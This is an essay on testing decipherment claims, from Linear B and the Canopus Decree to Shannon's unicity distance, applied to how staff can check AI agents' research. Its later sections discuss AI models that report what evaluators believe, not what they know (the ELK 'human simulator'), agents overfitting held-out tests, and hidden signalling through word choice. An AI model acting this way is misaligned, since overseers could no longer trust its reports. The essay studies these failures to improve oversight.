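Michael Ventris, an architect, expected the language of Linear B to be related to Etruscan. He studied how word endings changed to work out which signs probably shared a consonant or a vowel, and arranged the signs in a grid before giving them sounds. He then guessed that a few words on tablets from Crete were the names of Cretan towns, such as Knossos. Each sound he assigned also set the consonant or vowel of other signs in the grid, and Greek words began to appear. In June 1952 he sent other scholars a note asking whether the tablets were in Greek.

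There was good reason to be sceptical. On Ventris's account, the scribes left out many consonants at the ends of syllables, used the same signs for *l* and *r*, and did not distinguish *p* from *b* or *ph*. The signs *pa-te* could be *pater*, "father", or *pantes*, "all". Arthur Beattie, the professor of Greek at Edinburgh, argued in 1956 that rules this loose made it too easy to find Greek. People had made the same complaint about Newbold's table, and nobody could answer it by pointing out how well the translations read.

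By 1956, however, Ventris's supporters had better evidence. In 1952 the American archaeologist Carl Blegen had dug up more tablets at Pylos in southern Greece. He studied them the following spring and tried Ventris's sound values on one that had small drawings of vessels beside the words.

The signs next to a drawing of a three-legged cauldron and the number two read *ti-ri-po-de*, the Greek for "tripods" in the form used for exactly two. Those next to a single cauldron read *ti-ri-po*. A jar with four handles had *qe-to-ro-we* beside it, which begins with an early form of the Greek for "four". Jars with three handles had *ti-ri-o-we* or *ti-ri-jo-we*, and a jar with none had *a-no-we*, "without ears", since the Greeks called handles ears. Blegen asked Ventris in a letter in May 1953, "Is coincidence excluded?"

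A rough calculation suggests that the match is unlikely to be chance. Ventris had given sounds to at least 60 signs. If he had assigned them at random, the chance that four particular signs would read *ti-ri-po-de* would be 1 in 60<sup>4</sup>, or about 1 in 13 million. Beattie was right that loose spelling rules make a chance match more likely. But even if a reader would have accepted a thousand different spellings of "tripods", the chance would still be 1 in 13,000, and the words for the handles had to fit as well.

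The loose spelling rules also mattered less here than in an ordinary text, where a translator faced with *pa-te* can choose whichever Greek word makes sense. On the tripod tablet, the drawings showed what the words had to mean, and even someone who doubts the decipherment can recognize a three-legged pot. Ventris had already fixed the signs' sound values and Blegen only had to look them up, so the test did not depend on Blegen being neutral.

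Some doubters suggested that Ventris had seen the tablet before he settled the sound values of the signs. The dates make this unlikely, because he circulated his reading in June 1952, and the tablets excavated that summer still had to be cleaned before anyone could study them properly. It would also have been odd for him to base a decipherment on his best evidence and then leave that evidence for someone else to discover.

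The match is imperfect. The jars are called *di-pa*, which resembles Homer's *depas*, but the vowel is different and his is a drinking cup. Another entry seems to describe a tripod with only one foot, perhaps because it was damaged. The words for the tripods and handles also use only about a dozen signs. Ventris's grid linked the signs' values, so the match gave some support to the other signs too, but the tablet could not show that anyone had understood a difficult sentence about land or religion.

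### A second decree in Egypt

A comparable find for Champollion's method took longer. In 1866, 44 years after his letter to Dacier, the German Egyptologist Karl Richard Lepsius discovered another decree by Egyptian priests at Tanis in the Nile delta. The Canopus Decree, from 238 BC, honours Ptolemy III and his family and adds a day to the calendar every fourth year. Like the Rosetta Stone, it is bilingual, but its hieroglyphic text is complete, while much of the Rosetta Stone's has broken off.

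By then Egyptologists had translated many texts that had no Greek version. The Greek text of the new decree let them check whether they had been reading Egyptian correctly, and the comparison supported their method. The test was not especially hard, since in both decrees priests praise a Ptolemy, often in the same phrases, but it was a fair test for rival systems. Gustav Seyffarth, who had opposed Champollion for decades and never gave up his own system, could have used it to translate the new hieroglyphs and compared the result with the Greek.

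### Agreement and held-out evidence

Agreement between translators shows only that their method is repeatable, but a held-out text can show that the method is right, because the answer comes from someone the translators couldn't influence, such as a Persian king's scribe or a clerk at Pylos who drew a pot.

The value of a held-out text depends on what it tests. Kircher predicted the signs on missing pieces of an obelisk without understanding any of them. The tripod tablet was a better test because passing it required having the right sounds for the signs, not just noticing which signs tend to occur together.

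A check against a new text can't happen until someone finds one, whereas the Society arranged its comparison in about two months. The tripod tablet came to light within a year of Ventris's reading and the Vercelli match within four years of Kemble's, but Egyptologists waited more than four decades for the Canopus Decree. No such text has yet been found for the Phaistos disc.

People with plenty of material can hold some of it back for testing, so they do not have to rely on luck. Suppose a company's AI agents have developed a method for telling from a model's internal activity whether it is lying. The staff could run the method several times, or with several AI models, and see whether the answers agree, though this would not expose mistakes that the models share. The staff could also set aside conversations in which they already know whether the model lied, keep these from the agents, and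 test the finished method on them. As with the tripod tablet, success would support the method only for cases like the ones held back, because a model might lie about its own plans differently from how it lies about a simple fact.

The staff would also need to keep some conversations for later, because a held-out text loses much of its value as a test once people have used it. After 1844, editors used *The Dream of the Rood* to restore worn letters on the Ruthwell Cross. The restorations are probably right, but because they were based on the poem, their agreement with it is no longer evidence that the reading is correct. The conversations would lose their value in the same way if the agents saw their scores and revised their method to raise them. A high score on the same conversations might then mean only that the agents had learned the answers.

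## When a text alone can settle its translation

Nobody has found a second text to test readings of the Phaistos disc, but a long enough text can also be used to check its own translation. A wrong reading may make sense of five signs by luck, but it is much less likely to make sense of five hundred if the translator applies the same rules throughout. In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), the American mathematician Claude Shannon worked out how much text a reader needs before only one reading fits. He was writing about ciphers, where the codebreaker usually knows the language and lacks only the key.

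### Unicity distance

Shannon called this length the unicity distance. It equals the uncertainty of the key divided by the redundancy of each letter:

U = H(K) / D

Both quantities are in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty in a choice between two equally likely options. The key is what the reader must know to turn the signs into letters. Redundancy measures how much a language restricts its sequences of letters. A letter from a 26-letter alphabet could carry 4.7 bits if every string of letters meant something. In English it carries only about 1.5, because most strings are nonsense and a reader can often guess the next letter. The other 3.2 bits are redundancy.

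The formula comes from counting the wrong keys that would work by accident. Only about one in 2<sup>3.2n</sup> strings of *n* letters is sensible English. A wrong key turns the cipher into something like a random string, so if there are 2<sup>H</sup> keys, about 2<sup>H − 3.2n</sup> of them will produce sensible English by chance. While that number is large, a sensible text is weak evidence that the key is right, since many other sensible texts would fit the same signs. The number falls to about one when *n* reaches H/3.2.

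In a simple substitution cipher, each letter always stands for the same other letter. There are 26! possible keys, about 4 × 10<sup>26</sup>, which is 88.4 bits. In *Theoretical Security*, Pommerening divides this by 3.2 to get 27.6, so about 28 letters should be enough to identify the key. At 40 letters, the chance that any wrong key produces sensible English is about one in 800 billion.

The figure of 28 letters is an estimate. Shapiro, in *A Brief Guide to the Authentication of Cryptanalytic Claims*, assumes English is slightly more redundant and gets 25 letters, but recommends at least 31 before accepting a solution. Shannon reached about 27 by a different route and compared it with experience. He found that a cipher of 30 letters nearly always has only one solution, while with 20 it is usually easy to find several.

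The formula is less reliable when there are very few possible keys. A cipher that moves every letter the same number of places along the alphabet has only 26 keys, so by the formula two letters should be enough to determine the reading. In an example Shannon worked through, it took five. After four letters, two readings were still possible, and the wrong one was more likely.

Shannon thought his theory could help with disputed solutions, and one of his examples was the manuscript that Newbold claimed to have read. He considered a solution trustworthy if its key made sense of a text much longer than the unicity distance, but "highly suspicious" if the text was about that length or shorter.

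### What extra choices cost

A translator who allows more choices has a larger key and needs a longer text to justify it. Deciding whether to read from left to right or right to left adds one bit to the key, which requires a third of a letter more text. Deciding that two of the disc's 45 signs are really the same sign adds about ten bits, because there are 990 pairs to choose from, so each merger requires three more letters.

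In 1969 a serial killer in California who called himself Zodiac mailed a message of 340 symbols. David Oranchak, Sam Blake and Jarl Van Eycke solved it in December 2020 by dividing the message into sections, reading most of it in diagonal steps, reversing some words and accepting several misspellings. With so many choices, they might have found a message in any set of symbols.

Von zur Gathen, in *Unicity Distance of the Zodiac-340 Cipher*, worked out what each choice cost:

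| Choice | Bits |
|---|---|
| Which letter each of the 63 different symbols stands for | 296 |
| Where to divide the message into sections | 15 |
| How to reorder the symbols, and whether to reverse words | 8 |
| Up to 25 changes to individual letters | 244 |

The choice of letters alone would require a message of about 80 symbols. All the choices together require 152, and the message has 340, so the solution passes easily. The strange reading order added almost nothing to the required length. Permission to correct 25 letters added nearly as much as the whole substitution, because a correction could change any letter to any other.

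The most dangerous choices are those a translator can make again at every letter, because a longer text then adds choices as well as evidence. If each letter brings *f* bits of new choice, the required length becomes H(K) / (D − f). When *f* is as large as the redundancy D, no text is long enough. In a cipher with a random key as long as the message, for example, WNAIW could stand for RIVER, WATER or any other five-letter word.

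Newbold was in this position. His table gave him about one bit of choice per letter. Rearranging the resulting letters added 3.3 bits per letter, since a typical set of 55 Latin letters has about 2<sup>184</sup> different orders, even allowing for repeated letters. The total of 4.3 bits per letter was more than the redundancy of English, and Shapiro notes that most other European languages are about as redundant. A longer manuscript would therefore not have made his Latin more credible. This freedom also explains why he could accept hundreds of corrections to his letters and still get a text he liked.

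By contrast, the 393,216 readings that a critic counted for "Nebuchadnezzar" amount to less than 19 bits of ambiguity. A few more words of Akkadian would resolve it if each sign had the same value in every word.

By a similar estimate, the Phaistos disc may be long enough to settle its own translation. Suppose the disc is in a language that scholars know well, and each of its 45 signs always stands for one of 60 syllables. The key is then about 232 bits. If each sign has about three bits of redundancy, which is a guess based on English, about 77 signs would be enough, and the disc has 241. A strict reading that made good sense of the whole disc would deserve to be taken seriously.

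Stawell's reading was not strict. If her spelling rules allowed even eight readings of a sign each time it occurred, that would be three bits of choice per sign, and a disc ten times as long would not have helped her. The language may also be unknown, in which case no key will produce a text that anyone can recognise as right. Language Log's *Decipherment of Linear A* includes the argument that below a certain amount of text, nobody can prove or disprove a decipherment, with the disc as the main example.

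### Translating without parallel texts

Shannon's method needs a reader who can recognise a sensible message. Researchers who want to translate sperm whale calls do not know what whales talk about, and have no calls already paired with English translations. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022), in *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, asked when translation would still be possible.

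They assume that each message has a correct translation, the one a mermaid fluent in both languages would give. They also assume that different messages have different translations, and that the correct translator belongs to a known family of candidates. Finally, they assume that the researchers can score how plausible any English text is as a translation, perhaps with a language model, and that correct translations never score zero. The researchers then try every candidate on the recorded messages and keep the one whose translations are most plausible overall.

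This can work because some things are nonsense in any language, such as "I died 3 times tomorrow". A wrong translator will sooner or later produce nonsense, but the right one will not. Suppose a fraction α of all possible texts is nonsense, and a candidate mistranslates a fraction ε of the messages. Each message then has a chance of about αε of exposing it, so the chance that it survives *m* messages is about e<sup>−αεm</sup>. With |Θ| candidates, bad ones will probably remain until *m* is large enough to eliminate them all. This gives the main bound, apart from constants:

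error ≤ ln |Θ| / (α × min(m, |T|))

Here |T| is the number of different messages in the language. The bound resembles Shannon's formula, with the number of candidates in place of the number of keys and the amount of nonsense in place of redundancy. If there were as many candidates as there are substitution keys, and a tenth of all texts were nonsense, 10,000 messages would reduce the error to about 6 percent ignoring the bound's constants, or several times that including them. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that for some families of translators no method can do much better.

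The |T| in the formula explains why a more complex language is easier to translate in this model, although one might expect the opposite. A species with 200 possible messages can provide only 200 different tests, however long anyone records it.

Their other model makes the same point with facts about which animals eat which. Suppose the English sentences say that sharks eat salmon, salmon eat herring, sharks eat sharks, and herring eat small crustaceans. The three Welsh sentences are *bwytaodd siarc siarc*, *bwytaodd eog bennog* and *bwytaodd siarc eog*. *Bwytaodd* is in all three, so it probably means "eat". Only *siarc* occurs twice in one sentence, so it should be the shark. Sharks also eat *eog*, so that is the salmon, and salmon eat *bennog*, so that must be the herring.

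With fewer facts, two animals might occupy the same place in the pattern, and more sentences repeating those facts would not distinguish them. In this model, part of the error depends on α<sup>2</sup>d, where α now measures how well the two languages agree about the facts and *d* is the average number of connections per animal. If the agreement halves, each animal needs four times as many connections to keep that part of the error the same.

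The results cover how much information the messages contain, but not how long a computer would take to find the best candidate. They also depend heavily on the correct translator being in the family. Kircher's family of purely symbolic translations did not include the correct one, so a computer searching it would have returned the most plausible text about Osiris.

The practical results so far are modest. *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication* (2025) describes translating languages that AI agents developed while playing a game. The best score was 9.21 on BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations on a scale from 0 to 100. This was well above the baseline but far below ordinary machine translation. Of the game types described, the one that produced the most varied messages had the lowest BLEU scores, so variety alone does not make a language easier to translate.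 In the theory, complexity helps only when it gives a wrong translator more chances to contradict what the researchers already know.

Goldwasser and colleagues also consider how anyone could tell that a translation had succeeded. Millions of fluent, consistent translations would be a good sign, but the researchers raise the possibility that two beings could talk through a faulty translator and both find the conversation natural.

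### What guessing would score

A chance baseline is the score a person or program would get by guessing. A result means little until someone compares it with that baseline.

Shapiro gives an example from Shakespeare's Sonnets, where the critic R. L. Winnick noticed that three lines each contain all the letters of WRIOTHESLEY twice. Wriothesley was an earl to whom Shakespeare had dedicated other poems, and Winnick thought Shakespeare had hidden his name in the lines. But the Sonnets have more than 2,100 lines, and Shapiro calculates that about three would do so by chance. Winnick had checked sonnets by other poets and found the same rate, but he kept his theory, arguing that the three lines were especially important.

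Guessing can also score very well. *On the feasibility of dependency parsing of non-human sequences* (Ferrer-i-Cancho, Hobaiter and colleagues, 2026) studies programs meant to find the structure of a sequence. They link its units, which may be words, calls or gestures, into a tree that shows which ones belong together. Linguists can supply the correct trees for human sentences, but nobody has them for chimpanzees.

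They calculated what share of links a program would get right if it chose a tree at random. A sequence of *n* units has n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, and a tree uses n − 1 of them, so a random tree includes any given correct link with probability 2/n. With two units the guess is always right, because there is only one way to link them. On average, a random tree gets two-thirds of the links right with three units, half with four, and a tenth with 20.

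Chimpanzee calls usually come in very short sequences, so guessing does well on them:

| Sequences | Links that random guessing gets right, on average |
|---|---|
| Chimpanzee calls, two or more units | 79% |
| Chimpanzee calls, three or more units | 57% |
| Gelada calls, two or more units | 51% |
| Gelada calls, three or more units | 41% |
| Human sentences, up to 10 words | 28% |
| Human sentences, any length | 13% |

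Ferrer-i-Cancho and colleagues find this encouraging. Any program that does better than guessing must get at least 79 percent of the links in chimpanzee calls right, so researchers can know it is accurate without an answer key. The arithmetic is sound, but someone still has to show that the program does better than guessing. It could do worse if, for instance, it always linked neighbouring calls when the correct links were between calls further apart. The calculation also assumes that each sequence has a correct tree.

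A high score is less impressive when guessing also scores high. Guessing gets 79 percent of the chimpanzee links right, so a program that gets 85 percent right has covered six of the 21 points between guessing and a perfect score. For human sentences of any length, a program would cover the same share of the gap by scoring only 38 percent.

The staff overseeing AI agents need the same comparison. If the agents report that their lie detector classifies 95 percent of conversations correctly, the staff should ask how often the model lied. If the model told the truth in 95 percent of the conversations, a detector that labeled every one "honest" would score just as well.

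### The Klingon problem

In 2020 Paul Christiano described a problem in which the text may be enough to settle a translation, but the training is not enough to produce it. Suppose a language model learns from large amounts of English and Klingon, an alien language from *Star Trek*. None of the texts are translations of each other, and nobody speaks both languages. The model becomes fluent in both, so in some sense it has probably learned what the Klingon words mean. Christiano asked how anyone could train it to give those meanings in English, and to indicate when it was unsure or when English had no equivalent.

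The usual method is to train the model on human feedback. People compare two answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. But someone who knows no Klingon cannot tell which of two English translations is more accurate, so they can only choose the one that reads better.

Another method is debate, in which two models argue for different answers in front of a human judge. The models are meant to break their disagreement into smaller questions until they reach one the judge can answer. Suppose one model translates *qapla* as "great success" and the other as "minor success". They could quote passages that contain the word, but each would be only weak evidence, so the judge would have to combine a great many. The judge would also need to know what the other words in each passage meant, and the models could disagree about those too.

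The models may be unable to find the right passages, so a model could be right about *qapla* and still lose the debate. Spanish speakers cannot list all the sentences from which they learned a word's meaning, and a model's knowledge of Klingon may be equally hard to trace.

Christiano suggested training a second model, the helper, to explain Klingon phrases to a person. The person would read some Klingon with the helper's explanations and try to predict the next word. Training would reward the helper when the person predicted well. The person could then use the same helper to judge translations, and those judgments would train the translator.

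Anyone can check such a prediction by looking at the next word in the text. But a prediction can be right without any understanding, as it was when Kircher predicted the missing signs on his obelisk. The helper might simply tell the person the next word, or invent a story that leads to the right word for the wrong reason. In a discussion of the proposal, one reader imagined a list of fruit in which the next word was Klingon for "pineapple". A helper could say that the text was about a spiky fruit that goes on pizza, and the person would predict the word correctly.

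The proposal therefore needs a reliable way to prefer helpers that explain over helpers that only predict. This preference is a prior, a judgment about which helpers are more likely to be right, made before seeing the results. Christiano said nobody had a credible way to specify one for complicated programs, and called the idea a "vague hope". He later thought a crude preference for helpers that explain the meanings of terms might be good enough for translation. Defining a good explanation would be harder when a model has discovered something no person knows.

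### Reporting what people would believe

Christiano later founded the Alignment Research Center, which published a report in 2021 on the general problem of getting a model to tell people what it knows when they cannot check the answer. The report calls this problem eliciting latent knowledge. The center's announcement, *ARC's first technical report*, describes the main difficulty as learning to map an AI's model of the world onto a human's.

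The center's standard example is a diamond in a room with a security camera. A thief steals the diamond and tampers with the camera so that it still shows the diamond in place. An AI system that predicts what will happen in the room may have inferred this. If people ask whether the diamond is still there, a "direct translator" reports what the system has inferred and answers no, while a "human simulator" predicts what a person would conclude from the camera and answers yes. The two give the same answers whenever the camera shows the truth, so training on those cases cannot favor one over the other.

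In 2022 the center held a contest for solutions and received 197 proposals. *ELK prize results* describes the main kinds of proposal and how each might fail. One idea was to reward answers that vary with what the system knows, since a human simulator says yes whether or not someone has hacked the camera. But a model could earn this reward by choosing at random among explanations that fit what the camera shows. Another idea was to reward answers that helped a second AI with a task. But a model could give false answers and still pass the second AI useful information through its choice of words.

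*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proved some limits on what training can achieve. It distinguishes a truthful answer, which is correct, from an honest one, which is the model's best guess. Its first result is that if the evaluator makes mistakes the model can learn to predict, a model that is as good as possible at earning reward will give the answers the evaluator believes, including the wrong ones.

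Suppose Kircher's contemporaries had trained a model on hieroglyphs and rewarded the translations he approved. His method was consistent, so the model could have learned to predict his judgments. Even if it had been able to translate the obelisk correctly, as praise of Domitian, it would have received more reward for a translation about Osiris.

The other result applies even if the evaluator makes no mistakes during training. An engineer might label simple programs correctly but miss subtle errors in harder ones. A model trained on the simple programs could learn to predict either whether a program is correct or whether the engineer would think it is. Both would match every training label, so if nothing else in training favors one, the model may learn to imitate the engineer.

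The theorem gives no probability that this will happen, and real training methods may favour one kind of model over another. It covers methods that judge a model only by its behaviour, so researchers might still do better by examining the model's internal activity. Friedl and colleagues also assume that people and the model divide the world into the same things, which may be untrue of a model that has developed its own concepts.

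Whether the data determine the answer is a separate question from whether training makes the model give it. An honest model might still misread the Phaistos disc, because 241 signs may be too few to identify an unknown language. A model with a whole library of Klingon might know what *qapla* means and still tell people what they expect to hear. More text could help the honest model, but it would not make the other one honest.

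Researchers have begun to test whether models' statements reflect the information they have. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) describes asking a model how likely something is, then separately asking it to act in the same situation. If its actions follow the truth more closely than its stated probability can explain, the model has information that the stated probability leaves out. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) describes inferring each model's beliefs from many of its responses and using them to predict its other responses. The result was reassuring for the best models, whose single stated probabilities gave more than 90 percent of the same predictive performance. Weaker models' stated probabilities were much less informative.

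The first test needs questions whose answers the researchers know, so they cannot run it on Klingon. The second test checks whether a model's statements fit the rest of its behaviour, so a model that always acted on what people believed would pass.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model with evaluators of different quality and telling it which kind it faces. People would then ask for the answer that an ideal evaluator would approve. Since no ideal evaluator took part in training, the model would have to extend the pattern correctly. Researchers could try this on Akkadian, with beginners and intermediate students marking the translations during training. They would then ask the model for a translation that an expert would approve, and an Assyriologist who took no part in the training would mark it.

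## How much to rely on a claim while waiting for a check

The historian who read Stawell's hymn in 1911 had a book to finish and could not wait for someone to dig up a second disc. A company is in a similar position if it wants to release a model now but its safety report relies on a method that nobody can test for two years. Simple arithmetic can help to weigh the harm of waiting against the harm of trusting a false claim.

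### When silence is evidence

People tend to trust a claim more when it has been public for years without being refuted. How much more they should trust it depends on how soon someone would have refuted it if it were false. Suppose people expose false claims at a steady rate of *h* per year and never reject true ones. A false claim then has a probability of e<sup>−hT</sup> of lasting *T* years, while a true one is certain to last. So *T* years without a refutation multiply the odds that the claim is true by e<sup>hT</sup>.

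Two invented rates illustrate this for a claim that starts at even odds. If *h* is 0.3, false claims last a little over three years on average, and five quiet years raise the probability that the claim is true from 50 to about 82 percent. If *h* is 0.005, false claims last 200 years on average, and the same five years raise it only to about 51 percent. *When Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*, a psychology paper on how people learn from things that don't happen, starts from the similar idea that an absence should count for more when it was less expected.

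A false claim comes to light only if someone able to check it tries, finds the error and says so. The Phaistos disc may be too short for anyone to find the error in a reading. Some would-be decipherers of Cretan scripts made up a language for the purpose, which, Chadwick wrote in *The Decipherment of Linear B* (1970), "had the advantage that no one could prove them wrong". In such cases *h* is close to zero, and a century without a refutation is very little evidence that a reading is correct.

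Critics may also find an error and keep quiet. Arthur Evans was convinced that the Linear B tablets could not be in Greek, and few archaeologists dared to question his view of Minoan Crete. Chadwick reports that Alan Wace, who did question it, was excluded from digging in Greece for a long time as a result. Evans had noticed that two signs beside drawings of young horses could be read as *po-lo*, very like the Greek *polos*, "foal", but he rejected the reading because it was Greek.

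An overseer often doesn't know whether anyone is checking a claim, which limits how much silence can count as evidence for it. If there is an even chance that nobody is checking, a false claim has at least a 50 percent chance of surviving for any length of time, so silence can at most double the odds that the claim is true. However long it lasts, silence can't raise a claim that starts at even odds above a two-thirds probability of being true.

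Critics sometimes reject true claims too, as Thompson did with Knorozov's. If they reject false claims at a rate of *h* and true ones at a rate of *g*, the odds that a surviving claim is true grow by a factor of e<sup>(h−g)T</sup> over time *T*. When the two rates are equal, survival is no evidence that a claim is true. Survival is therefore evidence only when someone able to check the claim is trying to, and can tell good work from bad. For the company, a record of three capable teams trying and failing to break a result is better evidence than three years in which the result sat unread on a shared drive.

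### How sure to be before acting

Suppose an AI agent has invented a new way to screen training data for harmful material, and a reliable test of the method will be ready in two years. If the method works, using it will save the company $10 million a year. If it doesn't, harmful material will get through and the clean-up will cost $50 million. These figures are invented, but the same calculation can be used in other cases.

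Let *p* be the probability that the claim is true, *B* the yearly benefit if it is, *L* the loss if it is false, and *T* the years until the check. Using the claim now gains *BT* if it is true and loses *L* if it is false. On average this beats waiting when

p / (1 − p) > L / (BT)

In the example, *BT* is $20 million, so the odds must be better than 2.5 to 1, a probability of 71 percent. If the loss were $500 million, the odds would have to be better than 25 to 1, or 96 percent. The same evidence could justify using the method in the first case and waiting in the second.

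A longer wait lowers the threshold if the loss stays the same, because there is more benefit to gain. But the loss often grows as other people build on a claim. The company might train further models on the badly screened data, then use those models to produce more data. The table compares a fixed loss of $50 million with one that starts at $50 million and doubles every year until the check.

| Years until the check | Probability needed, fixed loss | Probability needed, doubling loss |
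|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 91% |
| 2 | 71% | 91% |
| 5 | 50% | 97% |
| 10 | 33% | 99.8% |

When a check is far off, that is a reason to go ahead if the loss from a false claim is fixed, but a reason to wait, or at least to stop others from building on the claim, if the loss doubles every year.

The threshold also falls if the company can reverse its decision. If it keeps the unscreened data and records which models it trained on the new selection, it might undo 90 percent of a $500 million loss. That would lower the required probability from 96 to 71 percent. The historian could similarly put the hymn in a footnote that begins "if Stawell is right", and leave it out of the second edition if she turns out to be wrong. People can also reverse a decision to reject a claim if they keep the evidence, which Maya scholars often failed to do.

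Some losses are permanent. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* warns that an undetected error in AI safety research could lead a company to deploy a misaligned AI, possibly with catastrophic results. Suppose the loss were $10 trillion and the benefit of going ahead were still $20 million. The company would need odds better than 500,000 to 1 that the research was right. Starting from even odds with *h* at 0.3, it would need about 44 quiet years to reach them, and it might never reach them if it were not sure that anyone was checking.

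The same arithmetic can be used to price an earlier check. If the screening method has an 80 percent chance of working and would lose the company $50 million if it failed, using it now is worth $6 million on average. A perfect test today would let the company use the method only if it worked, which would be worth $16 million on average. The company should therefore be willing to pay up to $10 million for the test, even though an 80 percent chance is high enough to justify using the method without one.

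### What a good record is worth

These calculations need a starting probability, which people often base on the claimant's past work. Few decipherers have had a better record than the Czech scholar Bedřich Hrozný had in 1915.

Archaeologists had found thousands of clay tablets at Hattusa, the Hittite capital, in what is now Turkey. The tablets were in cuneiform, so scholars could sound out many of the words, but nobody knew the language. Hrozný noticed the line *nu NINDA-an ezzatteni watar-ma ekutteni*. NINDA was a known Sumerian sign for bread. People eat bread, and *ezzatteni* resembled the Latin *edere* and German *essen*, "to eat". *Watar* looked like "water", so *ekutteni* probably meant "drink". *Bedřich Hrozný*, Falvey's profile for Radio Prague, gives Hrozný's translation as "Now you will eat bread and drink water".

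This was a guess, but others could check its consequences. If Hittite belonged to the same family as Latin, German and Sanskrit, its other words and endings should resemble theirs, and there were thousands of tablets to test this on. The guess was right, and in 1922 Hrozný published the Hittite law code.

Hrozný then tried scripts that nobody could read. In 1939 he connected the Indus script with hieroglyphs used by the Hittites, and claimed that Indo-European conquerors had ruled the Indus Valley. *Alphabet Key To History Of Mankind*, a history of writing, calls this "even less convincing" than earlier attempts. In 1949 he published a long book on the Cretan inscriptions that gave readings without explaining the method. As far as Chadwick could tell, Hrozný compared the Cretan signs with those of Egyptian, Phoenician, cuneiform, the Indus script and several others, and looked for a language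 related to Hittite. With so many scripts to choose from, he could nearly always find a sign that looked similar.

Chadwick prints Hrozný's translation of a tablet from Pylos beside the modern translation. Hrozný found two places of administration, a palace that has consumed everything, a bad field and a tribute that includes saffron. The tablet actually records that a priestess, some key-bearers and others hold leases, and it gives an amount of wheat. Both translations mention land and produce, but little else in them matches.

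Chadwick blamed Hrozný's false readings of the Indus and Cretan scripts on old age. Hrozný's serious stroke in 1944 may help explain the Cretan book, but he was only about 60 when he published his Indus reading. These scripts were also harder to decipher than Hittite, because he had to work out the sounds of the signs as well as the language. People who trusted him with them because he had deciphered Hittite were relying on his success at an easier kind of problem.

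A track record should therefore adjust the usual success rate for a task, not replace it. Suppose that one in 50 published readings of a wholly unknown script is right, and that a proven decipherer has five times the usual odds. The chance that the decipherer's reading is right is then only about 9 percent, though a reader who considered only the earlier success with Hittite might have put it at 80 percent.

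An author's fame can also make a lack of objections weaker evidence for a claim. Chadwick thought Hrozný's friends and pupils lacked the courage to tell him that his late work was bad. He also wrote that nobody took it seriously, which gives critics little reason to publish a refutation. If the author's fame reduces *h* from 0.3 to 0.1, five years without an objection raise a 50 percent probability to 62 percent instead of 82 percent. Someone who trusts a claim because its author is eminent, and again because nobody has objected, may be counting the author's eminence twice.

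People judging by past work would also have dismissed Michael Ventris. In *Emmett L. Bennett, Jr., Michael G.F. Ventris, Alice E. Kober, Cryptanalysis, Decipherment* (2017), Palaima writes that Ventris suggested in 1938, while still at school, that the language of the Cretan tablets was Sumerian. At 18 he published an article connecting it with Etruscan, which Palaima calls "truly misguided", and he kept trying Etruscan values until a few months before he announced his decipherment. He had only four years of school Greek, but he kept testing his ideas against the tablets and did not mind when the results went against him. That habit would have been a better guide to whether his 1952 note was worth reading than his earlier conclusions.

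Solving Hittite did not make Hrozný a good judge of other people's solutions either. Falvey reports that he stubbornly resisted his colleagues' decipherments, which turned out to be correct. A company might likewise go wrong if it relied on the AI model with the best record of solving problems to decide whether other models' solutions were right. It would need a separate record of how well the model judges solutions. It should also consider how closely the checked tasks resemble the new one, since thousands of correct answers about computer code are little evidence that a model can predict its successor's behaviour.

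### Recording what would count as failure

A claimant can make a false claim easier to expose by writing down a test and a date in advance. For a decipherment, the test could be a text that wasn't used to develop it. The Past's *Lost languages* recommends that someone other than the decipherer read that text.

Alice Kober's work on Linear B shows how to build tests into a claim. She used a grid like Ventris's before he did, without publicly guessing what sounds the signs stood for. Ventris wrote that each assumed sound set off a "chain reaction" that disproved arbitrary attempts, because a bad guess about one word would soon produce nonsense in others.

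The main objection is that claimants will choose tests they could pass without being right, like Kircher's prediction of the missing signs. To prevent this, a critic can choose the test, with an estimate made beforehand of how often false claims would pass it. Assume that a true claim always passes. If a false claim passes 80 percent of the time, passing multiplies the odds that the claim is true by only 1.25. If a false claim passes 5 percent of the time, passing multiplies those odds by 20, as much as ten quiet years would at *h* = 0.3.

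### Rewarding models after the outcome

Developers usually train AI models on judgments that people or other models make straight away. For forecasts, they can wait for the event and reward the model according to what happened. They can also avoid the wait by using past events the model does not know about.

In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a model to forecast using 5,120 questions about politics, business and other news. They gave the model only articles published before a cutoff date and asked for the probability of an event. A second model, which could read later news but not the forecasts, determined whether the event had happened. The reward was the logarithm of the probability that the first model had given to the actual outcome. A forecast of 90 percent gets −0.11 if the event happens and −2.30 if it does not. This penalizes overconfidence heavily,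 and a model gets the highest reward on average by reporting its actual estimate.

They then tested the model on 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. Lower is better, and answering 50 percent every time scores 0.25. The model scored 0.247 before training and 0.179 afterwards. It also beat a model seven times its size. The average gap between its stated confidence and how often it was right fell by about half.

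*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) got more training tasks from each outcome by having a model search for evidence and forecast the same event on several dates, so 1,028 events provided 3,965 tasks. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) also trained its model to search for evidence. The model became 30 to 40 percent better calibrated, meaning its stated probabilities came closer to how often events happened, and it made fewer searches.

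These forecasts are very different from the uncheckable claims for which help is most needed. In the study by Turtel and colleagues, the outcomes were known within days or weeks. A model that is well calibrated about next month's elections may be badly calibrated about an undeciphered script, and nobody can measure its calibration on the script until someone deciphers it.

Outcomes are also weak evidence of whether the reasoning was sound, since a bad argument can lead to a correct forecast. In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) examined 150 attempts by AI agents to forecast 30 events and looked for mistakes such as overstated evidence or faulty logic. The attempts with mistakes were right about as often as those without.

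To fix this, they rewarded the reasoning instead. A second AI model, which did not know the outcome, scored how well the agent searched, weighed evidence and updated its probabilities. It gave −1 for serious faults such as invented facts. With this training, the better of two versions improved its Brier score from 0.192 to 0.151 on 229 questions, and from 0.162 to 0.147 on another 126, on which humans scored 0.134.

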